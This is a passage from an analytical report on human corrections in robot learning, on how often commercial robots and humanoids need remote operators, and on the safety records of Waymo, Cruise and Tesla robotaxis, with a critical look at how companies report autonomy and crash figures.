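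The remedy is a value function that doesn't assume the operator is skilled. The software applies the penalty for failure at the end of the adaptation stage, so the fumbling in that stage counts as part of the failure and only the recovery after it counts as good. The value function also gives more weight to better outcomes. During training, an outcome above the prediction gets a weight of 0.7 and one below it gets 0.3. Suppose half the recordings from some situation end in a recovery worth −100 and half in a failure worth −500. An ordinary average would be −300, but the weighted estimate is −220. This higher estimate makes it harder for a mediocre rescue to count as an improvement. Only the best 30% of actions count as positive, and human actions must meet the same threshold.

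Videos of people doing the tasks with their own hands also helped. The researchers recorded 180 for each task, half of them failures, and used them to train the value function but not the policy. Without these videos, the value function overrated a half-wiped whiteboard.

Over three rounds, the robot's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. It is less certain exactly how the adaptation stage should be treated. In a test with a longer planning horizon, whiteboard successes fell from 13 of 20 trials (65%) to 10 of 20 (50%) when the penalty was applied at the moment of takeover, a difference that could easily be chance.

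*DexHiL* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to collect better corrections. The operator guides the arm by moving a marked cube in front of a camera and controls the robot's fingers with a glove. As with Li and colleagues' glove, the software copies only movement since the takeover. One person can correct the arm and hand together, whereas in an earlier system people could correct only the arm and a separate network controlled the hand.

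The researchers then keep only the part of each recording from the last intervention to the completed task, which removes the robot's mistake and any failed rescue. As in Sirius, corrections get half the weight in training. After three rounds on two tasks, pulling out a tissue and picking up a plush toy, the success rates were 20% and 30% higher than after training on the same amount of data collected in advance. This is a fairer test than comparing a policy with its own earlier version, because any extra data might improve a policy.

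Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ALOE*, find a different fault in the usual value function. It predicts what happened on average after a situation, no matter who was in control. If operators keep rescuing the robot when a phone is stuck halfway into its box, that situation gets a good score, although the current policy would fail from there. Their method instead scores an action chunk by estimating what the current policy would do next:

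*Q*(*s*, *a*) ≈ score during the chunk + γʰ · *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *s*′ is the situation after the chunk, *a*′ is the current policy's next chunk, *h* is the chunk's length in steps and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Two copies of the model make this estimate, and the software uses the lower one so as not to overrate unfamiliar actions. Training then imitates each recorded action more or less strongly according to its advantage. A clumsy correction should therefore have little influence, even though a human made it.

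Yang and colleagues used two-armed AgiBot robots and ran 60 trials per task. They started every method from the same policy, which had learned only from demonstrations.

| Success rate | Packing a phone | Folding laundry | Sorting products | Assembling a phone set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 5% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| DAgger | 43% | 43% | 82% | 55% |
| AWR | 65% | 52% | 80% | 80% |
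| RECAP | – | – | – | 70% |
| ALOE | 80% | 59% | 87% | 95% |

DAgger here means imitating only the successful data, and on sorting it does nearly as well as ALOE. A better value function helped most on the two phone tasks, where a small misalignment makes the attempt fail. It may also have made the robot less dependent on the objects it trained on. With products the robot had never handled, ALOE succeeded in 69% of trials and AWR in 39%.

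The comparison with RECAP should be treated with some caution because Yang and colleagues wrote their own version of it, on an older base model and for only one task. In their test AWR did better than RECAP, while Amin and colleagues found the opposite. AWR and RECAP differ by only six trials out of 60 on the phone set, so neither result gives a dependable ranking. ALOE's lead over RECAP is 15 trials, which is unlikely to be luck but could still reflect how Yang and colleagues rebuilt RECAP.

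### Corrections in words

A person can also correct the robot's choice of step and leave the movement to the policy. Physical Intelligence's models since π0.5 can write a short subtask, such as "pick up the coffee cup", before producing the movements for it. The person's spoken instruction replaces that text. The recording then pairs a camera image with a better subtask, and this data can train the model to choose well by itself. Levine described this coaching to Patel in the example of the cup and the sink.

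A person can coach a robot by voice without using controls or matching the robot's posture to their hands, so there is no clumsy adaptation stage. Coaching helped π0.7 a lot with the air fryer, so the model's weakness was probably more in ordering the steps than in moving the arm. A robot that keeps missing the air fryer's handle would need a teleoperator.

A large language model can replace the human teacher, as in *ESI* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It looks at the scene and chooses a subtask, such as "Left arm: Grasp red block". The VLA proposes an action chunk, and the language model accepts it, accepts part of it or replaces it with its own movement. After each round of attempts, software revises the language model's written guidance, adds frequently used operations to a shared list of skills, and retrains the VLA on the actions that worked.

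The training data includes successful subtasks, even from attempts that failed overall, and what the VLA did after it regained control. Cai and colleagues had seen the VLA return to its old approach as soon as the language model handed back control, which undid the correction. Training on good continuations is meant to prevent this. Human-operated systems could use the same method, since their policies also have to continue from wherever the operator leaves the arm.

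On ten tasks from the RoboDojo benchmark, GPT-6 Astra and the π0.5 model together succeeded 49.4% of the time on average, compared with 36.6% for a leading published system that also combines a language model with a robot policy. The pair packed objects into a box in 10 of 20 attempts, while GPT-6 Astra alone had never succeeded and π0.5 alone had succeeded in 2.67% of attempts. The pair's scores measure how well π0.5 does with help, because the language model keeps planning and correcting during the test. Automatic corrections could be far cheaper than human ones, but a system that completes about half the tasks can't yet guarantee a customer's order as a human operator can.

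### Corrections or practice?

RECAP's gains come from both corrections and unaided practice, and a developer deciding how many operators to employ would want to know how much each contributes. Practice alone can produce large gains. Amin and colleagues used no corrections on T-shirts and shorts, and two rounds of practice still raised throughput by half. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the second mainly made the robot faster.

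The goal of another experiment was to remove one fault, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. The shirt was laid out in a way that often caused the mistake, and after two rounds of 600 attempts the policy succeeded 97% of the time. The main text attributes this to practice alone, but the appendix of the 2025 version lists 658 episodes with corrections for the same experiment, so the result isn't reliable evidence that practice was enough.

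In the conference version, Amin and colleagues also ran the opposite test. They left out the unaided attempts and trained only on demonstrations and corrections, and the policy did worse at folding T-shirts and shorts. They conclude that the balance between attempts and corrections depends on the task and that using both usually works best. But the earlier version reports no corrections for this task. If that is right, the test shows that unaided attempts add something to demonstrations and provides little evidence about corrections. They published no such breakdown for espresso and boxes, where operators did intervene.

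The best evidence for corrections comes from the other studies. Han and colleagues compared corrections with an equal amount of ordinary data, and their comparison suggests that corrections improve the model more per recording than demonstrations do. *ROVE* shows that the amount of correction matters less than expected. Success rose by 35 points on the whiteboard task, where operators were in control 25.5% of the time, and by 30 points on the toaster task, where they were in control only 4.5% of the time. Plain imitation failed in that study, which shows that bad corrections can be worse than none.

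The results suggest that corrections are more useful early on, when a policy fails so often that it would seldom discover how to recover by itself. Practice becomes more useful once the policy usually succeeds and the aim is speed and consistency. Amin and colleagues still needed people to label every practice attempt and reset the scene, although one person can do this for several robots more easily than teleoperate them.

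Corrections also become scarce as a policy improves. When Yang and colleagues trained their robot to assemble phone sets, the share of recorded frames under human control fell from 81.2% to 6.0%. RECAP used 360 episodes with corrections in each round of box assembly. If the robot failed at only one box in 100, it would have to attempt 36,000 boxes to produce 360 such episodes. At ten boxes an hour, a single robot would need about five months of continuous work, while a fleet of 100 would need a day and a half. A developer with few robots can collect corrections faster by repeatedly staging a known failure, as Amin and colleagues did with the collar.

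## How often do working robot arms and humanoids need help?

When Amin and colleagues tested π∗0.6, they published their time limits and the number of attempts. Companies with paying customers publish much less. Many give a single percentage without defining it, and some of the best-known deployments have no public intervention rate. The companies' reports suggest that a good robot arm on a narrow job still needs human help several times a shift, and that humanoids cleaning homes need it nearly all the time.

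### Laundry and packing

The most useful workplace figures come from Weave and Ultra. Both companies measured their own robots, and Physical Intelligence published the results in February 2026.

Weave counts interventions per full load of laundry. It reports that interventions halved when the π0.6 base model's pretraining included Weave's data, compared with a version whose pretraining did not. Both versions were fine-tuned on Weave's task data. Adding the data to pretraining also cut missed grasps by 42%, though Weave counts a miss only when the robot fails at least two grasps in a row.

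Weave shows absolute numbers, which a laundromat owner would want, only as bars in a chart. The scales stop at 20 interventions and 35 missed-grasp sequences per load, so the better version needs at most about 10 interventions and has at most about 20 such sequences. Ten interventions would still be a lot, since that would be one for every four garments in a load of 40.

Weave doesn't give the number of loads either, and the result could be much weaker than it looks if there were only a few. Suppose each version folded one load, and the first needed 16 interventions while the second needed 8. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time. With ten loads each and the same averages, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

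What counts as an intervention is also unclear, though Weave mentions that its remote specialists step in to get "presentable final folds". The number of interventions therefore depends partly on how neat customers expect the folds to be.

Ultra's 96.4% autonomy figure comes from one full shift of packing real orders at a customer's site, which the company filmed in a continuous shot. If the shift lasted eight hours, people were in control for about 17 minutes. Ultra doesn't report how many times they intervened. Its throughput chart covers 125 to 175 items an hour, so the robot may have packed around 1,200 items. If each intervention lasted a minute, the robot needed help about once every 69 items, but if each lasted 15 seconds, it needed help about once every 17.

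Ultra separately reports that success rates rose from π0.5 to π0.6, and that adding its own data to pretraining raised throughput further. These charts have error bars, which Weave's seem to lack, but Ultra doesn't define success. If operators had rescued every failed order, both models would have scored close to 100%, so the success chart, whose scale runs from 85% to 100%, probably shows how often the policy succeeded by itself. Ultra also says the new model caused "less fatigue for our remote intervention team", which suggests that the older one needed help often enough to tire people.

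### Car factories

The humanoid maker Figure ran its Figure 02 robots at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where they took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture for welding. In Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the company reports more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts loaded over an 11-month deployment. It also lists three measures of performance, each with a target:

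| Measure | Definition | Target | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | time to load the parts and complete one cycle | 84 seconds, of which 37 for loading | none |
| Placement accuracy | share of cycles with all three parts loaded correctly | above 99% per shift | none |
| Interventions | times a person must pause or reset the robot | zero per shift | none |

Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) noted that Figure had shared no data on how well the two robots met the targets, which readers can easily mistake for achievements.

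At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts take 30,000 cycles. Over 1,250 hours, that averages about 150 seconds per cycle, compared with the 84-second target. At the target speed, the same work would have taken over 40% less time. The running time may include waiting for the production line, so the average doesn't prove that the robots were slow, but some of the extra time could have been stops for human help.

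The 1,250 hours equal 125 ten-hour shifts, which is about the number of weekdays in the six months of daily running that Figure reports. So probably one robot worked at a time, completing about 240 cycles per shift. At that pace, the accuracy target allows two bad cycles a day. Someone presumably has to straighten a misplaced part before the welding starts. Figure's definition of an intervention includes only pausing or resetting the robot, so a worker could fix both parts and the shift would still have zero interventions.

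The definition also leaves out repairs. Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" and names the forearm as the part that failed most. Customers have to plan for technicians as well as operators, and a technician needs longer to repair a broken wrist than an operator needs to help a stuck robot.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports a proof of concept in which a humanoid running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is impressive for a general-purpose model, but it would miss Figure's accuracy target. At 240 attempts a shift, a 4% failure rate means about ten failures per shift. People might have to step in less often than that if the robot retries successfully, or more often if they also help with attempts that end up succeeding.

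### Digit in warehouses

Agility Robotics, whose humanoid Digit moves plastic boxes called totes, has the longest record. The company had to disclose its finances because it was preparing to list on the stock exchange in 2026 by merging with a shell company. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reports from the September 2026 filing that Agility had $1.8 million in sales and a $140 million operating loss in 2025. Agility also said that Digit had logged more than 65,000 operating hours at nine customer sites.

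That is 52 times the running time at BMW, but it's unclear what Digit was doing during those hours. Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* links the total to "deployment commitments across nine customer facilities", and a customer can commit to a deployment before the robots start regular work.

Agility's accounts provide another check on the 65,000 hours. The company plans to rent out its next model for $8,500 a month. *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026) found that any rental income in 2025 falls within a line of the accounts worth $213,349. The same line was $244,375 in 2024. At the planned price, the two years together would pay for about 54 robot-months, or about 18,000 hours if each robot worked two shifts a day. The remaining hours must have come from other sources, such as robots that customers had bought, cheaper contracts, unpaid trials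 or work in other years. Trial hours are still evidence about the robot, but engineers may have been standing next to it.

Customers provide a little confirmation. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026), the logistics company GXO says Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at its site in Flowery Branch, Georgia. Digit lifts each tote from a smaller mobile robot and puts it on a conveyor. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Agility lists three robots at GXO and claims about 98% accuracy "while on-task".

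The commercial agreement with GXO began in June 2024. If the total is not far above 100,000, the robots have moved about 160 totes per weekday since then, while the BMW robots loaded about 720 parts per shift. The jobs differ, but the low average probably means that Digit worked for only part of most days. The phrase "while on-task" is therefore important, because it excludes time when the robot is idle, charging or waiting for someone to fix it. If the 98% figure held for every tote, about 2,000 went wrong, or roughly three per weekday.

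Nexithon Technologies points out that nobody publishes how many totes Digit moves per hour, how often it is available or what share of its tasks need a person. GXO is expanding its use of Digit to two more sites, so the robot must be good enough to keep. But GXO's chief executive has said that the company has not yet made a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years.

### Factories in China

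Far more humanoids come from China, but most have no record of doing work. Nexithon Technologies cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide last year and only a few thousand are doing work. People bought most of the others for entertainment.

The best Chinese result is from an eight-hour trial in which a G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error. (Nexithon Technologies prints the maker's name as PIABOT, but the robot is probably AGIBOT's G2.) It made each seat-belt component in 12.9 seconds instead of 18. At that speed, 2,283 tasks take slightly more than eight hours, so the robot must have worked almost without pause, and nobody can have spent long helping it.

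This is a stronger result than a success rate from a few dozen attempts, but zero errors in 2,283 tasks is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.13%, or three errors in a shift of the same length. The job is also very regular, because a factory can present every component in the same position. Fabric is harder to handle. Nexithon Technologies reports that Aitu's sewing robots separate pieces of cloth with 97% success, so they fail on about one piece in 33. It isn't clear whether a person or the robot deals with that piece.

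The CODEW's *Autonomous & Robotics Watch* (2026) reports that in October AGIBOT proposed that the industry measure robots' productive work instead of counting how many robots a maker has shipped. Productive work is a better measure, but developers could still hide their reliance on remote operators if work done with remote help gets full credit.

### Cleaning and chores at home

Homes are harder for a robot than factories because nobody arranges the objects for it. Companies selling home robots therefore rely much more on human help, and most of them admit it.

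The best-known home humanoid is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, gives the price as $20,000, or $499 a month. In July 2026, 1X still planned to put the first robots in American homes at the end of the year, and expected operators to control them at first. Because this was only a plan, it provides no record of how often NEO needs help in ordinary use.

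1X uses remote "Expert" sessions for tasks that NEO doesn't know. Sacra's *1X Teleoperated Home Robot Service* describes an app in which owners list chores and book sessions. A trained operator then controls the robot through a virtual-reality headset, and the recording helps train the model. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) summarizes the plan as selling gentle hardware with a human backup, so that 1X can enter homes early and collect data there. This applies Levine's flywheel to household customers. The robot can be useful on the first day, but how useful it is depends on when an operator is free.

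Humanoids are already cleaning homes in San Francisco. In October, Frandino's Reuters article *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* described one company's bet that they can cope with cluttered, unpredictable rooms where automation has struggled. Tau Robotics started its cleaning service in the city in late July. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that its robots vacuum, wipe counters, empty the trash and clear light clutter for $30 an hour. They don't use ladders, work outdoors or touch medication, cash or biohazards. Customers need an invitation and visits last at most an hour, according to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*.

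Tau is unusually open about its reliance on human operators. Its chief executive, Alex Koch, said that current AI can't fully control a humanoid, as Humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco* reports. A person operates the robot from a central location with help from AI. Counting interventions would make little sense here because the person is the normal controller. The service is close to full teleoperation, though how close depends on what the AI does between the operator's commands.

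Shenzhen Government Online describes a pilot in Shenzhen in which the robot company X Square Robot and the household-services platform 58.com send robots to homes together with human cleaners, so the robot's helper is in the room. X Square's chief operating officer contrasts its model with robots that depend on scripts or remote control. The robotics researcher Chris Paxton likes the arrangement because it lets a company "scale from 70% to 90% to 99% autonomy naturally".

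Paxton's percentages describe a path and were not measured in the pilot. They would also be hard to measure. If the robot wipes the table and the cleaner does the bathroom, the robot's log may contain no interventions, even though a person did half the work. A fair count would have to list everything the customer asked for and record who did each part.

### What a remote operator can see

A remote operator helping a robot in a warehouse mostly sees shelves and parcels. In a home, the operator needs live video of the rooms, which may show children, letters or someone just out of the shower. Mielnik mentions doubts about the privacy of NEO's owners for this reason. The same concern applies to Gatsby, another San Francisco cleaning service that uses remote operators. Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* reports that Gatsby has not fully explained what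 an operator can see, or whether it stores video and maps of the home. Gatsby does promise to replace anything the robot breaks.

A company can blur faces or bar the robot from certain rooms, but the operator still needs a clear view of whatever the robot is handling, which could be a bank statement on the kitchen table. Tau refuses to handle medication and cash, which probably reduces this privacy problem as well as the risk of theft. It also requires an adult to stay at home for the whole visit, which gives the customer some control but removes much of the convenience.

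Residents' privacy also depends on how an intervention starts. When a session is booked in an app, the household knows when a stranger will be watching and can tidy things away. A robot that calls for help whenever its failure detector raises an alarm needs an operator for less time, but residents can't predict when. It is also most likely to call when something unusual is happening, which may be when they least want to be seen. Privacy therefore doesn't improve in proportion to the share of time the robot works on its own, and ten unexpected minutes of being watched could bother residents more than a booked hour.

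The company wants to keep the video of each failure and correction for training after the visit, while the customer may want it deleted the same evening. Remote assistance could reduce this conflict in some cases, because an operator who only has to click on the right mug can work from one cropped picture, while someone steering the arm needs a continuous view.

### Why the figures don't make a ranking

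| Robot and job | Reported figure | Source of the figure | Period | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weave, laundry | 50% fewer interventions per load | Weave | not given | number of loads, definition of an intervention |
| Ultra, packing | 96.4% autonomy | Ultra | one shift | number of interventions, results on other shifts |
| Figure 02, BMW | targets only: above 99% accuracy, zero interventions | Figure | 1,250 hours | all three results |
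| Humanoid with Gemini models, Mercedes-Benz | 96% success | Google DeepMind | proof of concept | how often people helped |
| Digit, GXO | about 98% accuracy while on-task | Agility | not given | time off task, share of tasks needing a person |
| G2, seat-belt parts | no errors in 2,283 tasks | probably the maker | eight hours | performance on later days |
| Tau, home cleaning | a person operates the robot | Tau | since July 2026 | how much the AI contributes |

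Each company counts something different, so the second column can't be used to rank G2 above Ultra. One robot could produce several of these figures on the same day. Suppose a packing robot handles 1,200 items in eight hours. Remote operators take over 40 times, for 26 seconds each, and a worker on site later corrects 24 other items the robot misplaced. Nobody has to pause or reset it. The robot is 96.4% autonomous by Ultra's measure, and it had no interventions by Figure's definition if a remote takeover doesn't count as a pause. Its placement accuracy is 98%, and its unaided success rate is 94.7% because 64 items needed a person.

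The jobs also differ, so a robot that needs ten interventions on a mixed load of laundry may well have a better policy than one that needs none on identical seat-belt parts.

Companies also choose which period to publish. If a robot's autonomy share averages 93% and typically varies by two percentage points from shift to shift, the best of 20 shifts will be close to 97%. Nothing suggests that Ultra published its best shift, but a customer can't rule that out without seeing the others. Weave's comparison is less exposed to this problem because both versions of the model did the same kind of work for the same company. It is better evidence that the model improved than Ultra's 96.4% is that its robot is reliable, though it shows less about how much help Weave's robot needs now.

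Nearly all the numbers come from companies that sell the robot or the model. They may still be accurate, but outsiders have little chance to correct them if they aren't. Nexithon Technologies found that the manufacturer Schaeffler has twice said three Digit robots work in its American plants, while Agility's slides list eight. Since the two companies disagree about a simple count, outsiders have reason to be wary of an accuracy rate that only one of them has measured.

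Some of the human help may not be visible. According to interviews in Wired cited by 钟, engineers had programmed some of NEO's movements in a demonstration video in advance, or controlled them live. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked how robot makers labelled ten of their own videos and found none that stated when a person was steering. Three, all from Figure, stated that the robot was acting autonomously, and one from AGIBOT was partly labelled. Five, from Unitree, Boston Dynamics and UBTECH, gave no indication, and Token Runner couldn't check the one from 1X.

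People who see a robot screw in a light bulb will usually assume that it did so alone and expect the same from the one they buy. If the demonstration has no label saying how the robot was controlled, they can't tell whether a person was operating it. A company that logs only full takeovers may also publish a misleading autonomy share. Its figure may count time as autonomous even when an operator helped by clicking on the right parcel or telling the robot what to do next.

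## What have self-driving cars shown about withdrawing the human?

Robotaxi companies have gone much further than robot makers in withdrawing the human. Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, while remote staff stand by to help when a car sends a request. Robot makers can choose which of their figures to publish, but since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required robotaxi companies to report crashes.

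### From the driver's seat to a desk

Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, began in 2009 with people behind the wheel. By autumn 2012 the software could drive on freeways, so Google lent cars to employees for their commutes. The volunteers promised to watch the road and knew that cameras were filming them. One still turned round at 65 miles per hour to search the back seat for a laptop that could charge a phone. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that others had put on make-up or fallen asleep. Google gave up on a car that drives while its owner supervises, and set out to build one that needs no attention from the people inside.

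Trained test drivers stayed in the seat for years, but the plan no longer relied on untrained owners to supervise the car. The Tempe crash showed that paid operators can stop watching too, so this stage also carries risk.

Robotaxi companies have since followed roughly the same steps. First a test driver sits at the wheel, then an employee rides in another seat, and finally the car drives with nobody from the company on board. Companies usually repeat some of these steps for each new city and for harder driving conditions.

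| | Waymo | Cruise | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public rides with an employee in front | 2017, Phoenix | none | June 2025, Austin |
| Public rides with no employee on board | 2020, Phoenix | 2022, San Francisco | January 2026, Austin |
| Later expansion | San Francisco 2022, Los Angeles 2023, Austin 2024, freeways 2025 | all of San Francisco at all hours, August 2023 | cars without a steering wheel, September 2026 |
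| Main setback | freeway rides halted twice in 2026 | permits suspended, October 2023 | none comparable |

Driverless cars came to operate at higher speeds and in more kinds of weather as their service areas grew. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, got its first permit to charge for driverless rides in June 2022. The permit covered part of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, and excluded heavy rain and fog. Most driverless operation in snow is still to come. None of the five areas in Waymo's published safety analysis gets much snow, but The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads* reports that Waymo was testing in downtown Detroit by October 2026 with nobody in the front seats.

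### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo, they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023, or 0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77. The comparison, which follows the peer-reviewed method of Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, works like this:

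1. Waymo counts its cars' crashes in which anyone was hurt, no matter who was at fault, and divides by the miles driven.
2. For the human rate, its researchers use police reports and traffic estimates from the same counties, for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.
3. They count vehicles in crashes, not crashes. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.
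4. They raise the human rate, because the police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes.
5. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes.

The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities. Without the correction based on it, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer. The researchers made no correction for crashes that caused serious injury or death, of which the cars had about three instead of 58. The count of three could be slightly low, because Waymo leaves out a crash until it has the police report.

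The estimate has also barely changed as Waymo has driven farther and in more cities. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes. Waymo has since driven 38 times that distance.

The best outside check is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It uses crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and includes only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Results varied by city, with only 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer, but it covers only injury crashes, runs to 2026 and adjusts for the districts where the cars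 drive.

IIHS still had to rely on crash reports and mileage from Waymo. Insurance claims differ because other drivers file them. A study of 25.3 million miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers generally, and 90% fewer than for people driving the newest cars. Waymo collaborated on the study with the insurer Swiss Re.

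The evidence that these cars injure fewer people than average drivers is strong, but it doesn't show how they compare with a sober, attentive driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. Waymo also can't yet adjust for the time of day, although people crash more late at night. In the terms used for packing robots, 82% is a result with help, because it describes the car together with its remote helpers, and nobody outside Waymo can calculate the unaided result.

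### The return of the driver on freeways

The human rates in Waymo's comparison exclude freeways, where withdrawing the driver has gone worse. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered a stretch of U.S. Route 101 closed for construction. Another had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic, according to Campbell's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety".

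Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in other states too. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts five areas that had them, including Phoenix and Miami. Rides on ordinary streets continued. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that Waymo will keep testing on freeways with trained specialists, so the company has put people back in the car for freeway driving.

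Waymo says nobody was hurt and no car hit anything in these incidents. A crash rate therefore does not count them, although a car driving among road workers is plainly dangerous. It also omits cars that get in the way without hitting anything. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and notes that such delays rarely appear in the data companies must report.

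The DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and Waymo had made changes, but its cars kept entering construction zones. A developer can easily believe an update has fixed a rare fault, because the fault would seldom have appeared in the following weeks even without the update.

### Cruise

In April 2023 Cruise reported that its cars had 54% fewer collisions in their first million driverless miles than human drivers in a comparable setting. In August California let the company charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet at the DMV's request.

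On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began a routine pull-over to the kerb and dragged her, trapped underneath, about 20 feet (6 metres). On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, judging the cars unsafe and saying that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise had not made sure that officials saw the part of the video in which the car dragged her. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

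A driverless car is supposed to pull over when something goes wrong. In this case, pulling over caused severe harm because the software had misjudged what happened. A person in the driver's seat would probably have kept the car stopped and got out to look, but a remote operator could hardly have understood the scene before the car moved again.

Outsiders can't say much about how Cruise's overall safety compared with Waymo's. IIHS found 50 Cruise crashes that were serious enough to report to the police, but couldn't calculate a crash rate without Cruise's mileage. Companies have to report their crashes to NHTSA, but not how far their cars drive.

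### Tesla, with and without monitors

Tesla moved fastest to withdraw the human. Its Austin service began in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). Tesla started removing these observers seven months later, on 22 January 2026.

The fullest recent count, from a newsletter critical of Tesla, is based on the company's reports to NHTSA. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports 19 crashes with monitors on board and 24 in the nearly two million miles driven without them up to September. It gives no mileage for the monitored cars, so nobody can compare the two crash rates or tell from these counts whether removing the monitors made the cars less safe.

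Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but the fleet was growing quickly. On 22 July, Tesla announced that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). If they had driven 400,000 to 700,000 miles by the end of July, the first nine crashes would work out at 13 to 23 per million miles, and the 15 in August and September at 9 to 12. Crashes per mile therefore probably didn't rise. Tesla's "zero" isn't very informative, because Tesla decides which incidents are notable and, by Motorhead's count, there had already been several crashes.

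One of the driverless crashes sent someone to hospital. It may be the crash described in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, in which a car drove over a pothole in Dallas at 29 miles per hour and a passenger reported seeking medical care. At Waymo's rate, two million miles would produce only one or two injury crashes, so it is too early to rank the companies on injuries.

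In September Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards, some of which may assume that a vehicle has such controls (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts eight crashes in two months. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of them happened in driverless service at about 8 km/h or less, and that both crashes with injuries happened in faster tests with a test driver on board.

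### What the people at the desks can do

Remote staff can supply judgement in an odd situation but not fast reactions. The truck company Aurora sets the strictest limits on its remote staff. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that they can tell a driverless truck about an unusual road closure but can't steer it, and that the truck pulls off the road by itself if nobody answers. Senator Edward Markey sent the same questions to seven companies in February 2026 and published all their replies.

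A Waymo car sends each question to a pool of human agents, and software picks one who is certified for that kind of question. The agent answers within seconds on average, then returns to the pool. The car keeps driving in the meantime, and Waymo's reply states that the car resolves most questions before an agent answers. Some questions are trivial, such as whether the cabin is clean. For others, an agent proposes a path around an obstacle, and the car checks it against what its sensors detect. In one Waymo video, a car waits for a cyclist to pass before taking the path an agent proposed.

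The car can't check every answer this way. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on wrong information from an agent. A car can reject a path when its sensors show a cyclist there. But it asks a person what a scene means because it isn't sure, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

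Tesla's remote staff have more control over the car than Waymo's. They can change its path, nudge it forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Tesla said in its reply that this gets a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for someone to fetch it. The car has to be stationary first, and the software checks the connection. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist move a stopped car onto the hard shoulder at 2 miles per hour, but had never used it outside training.

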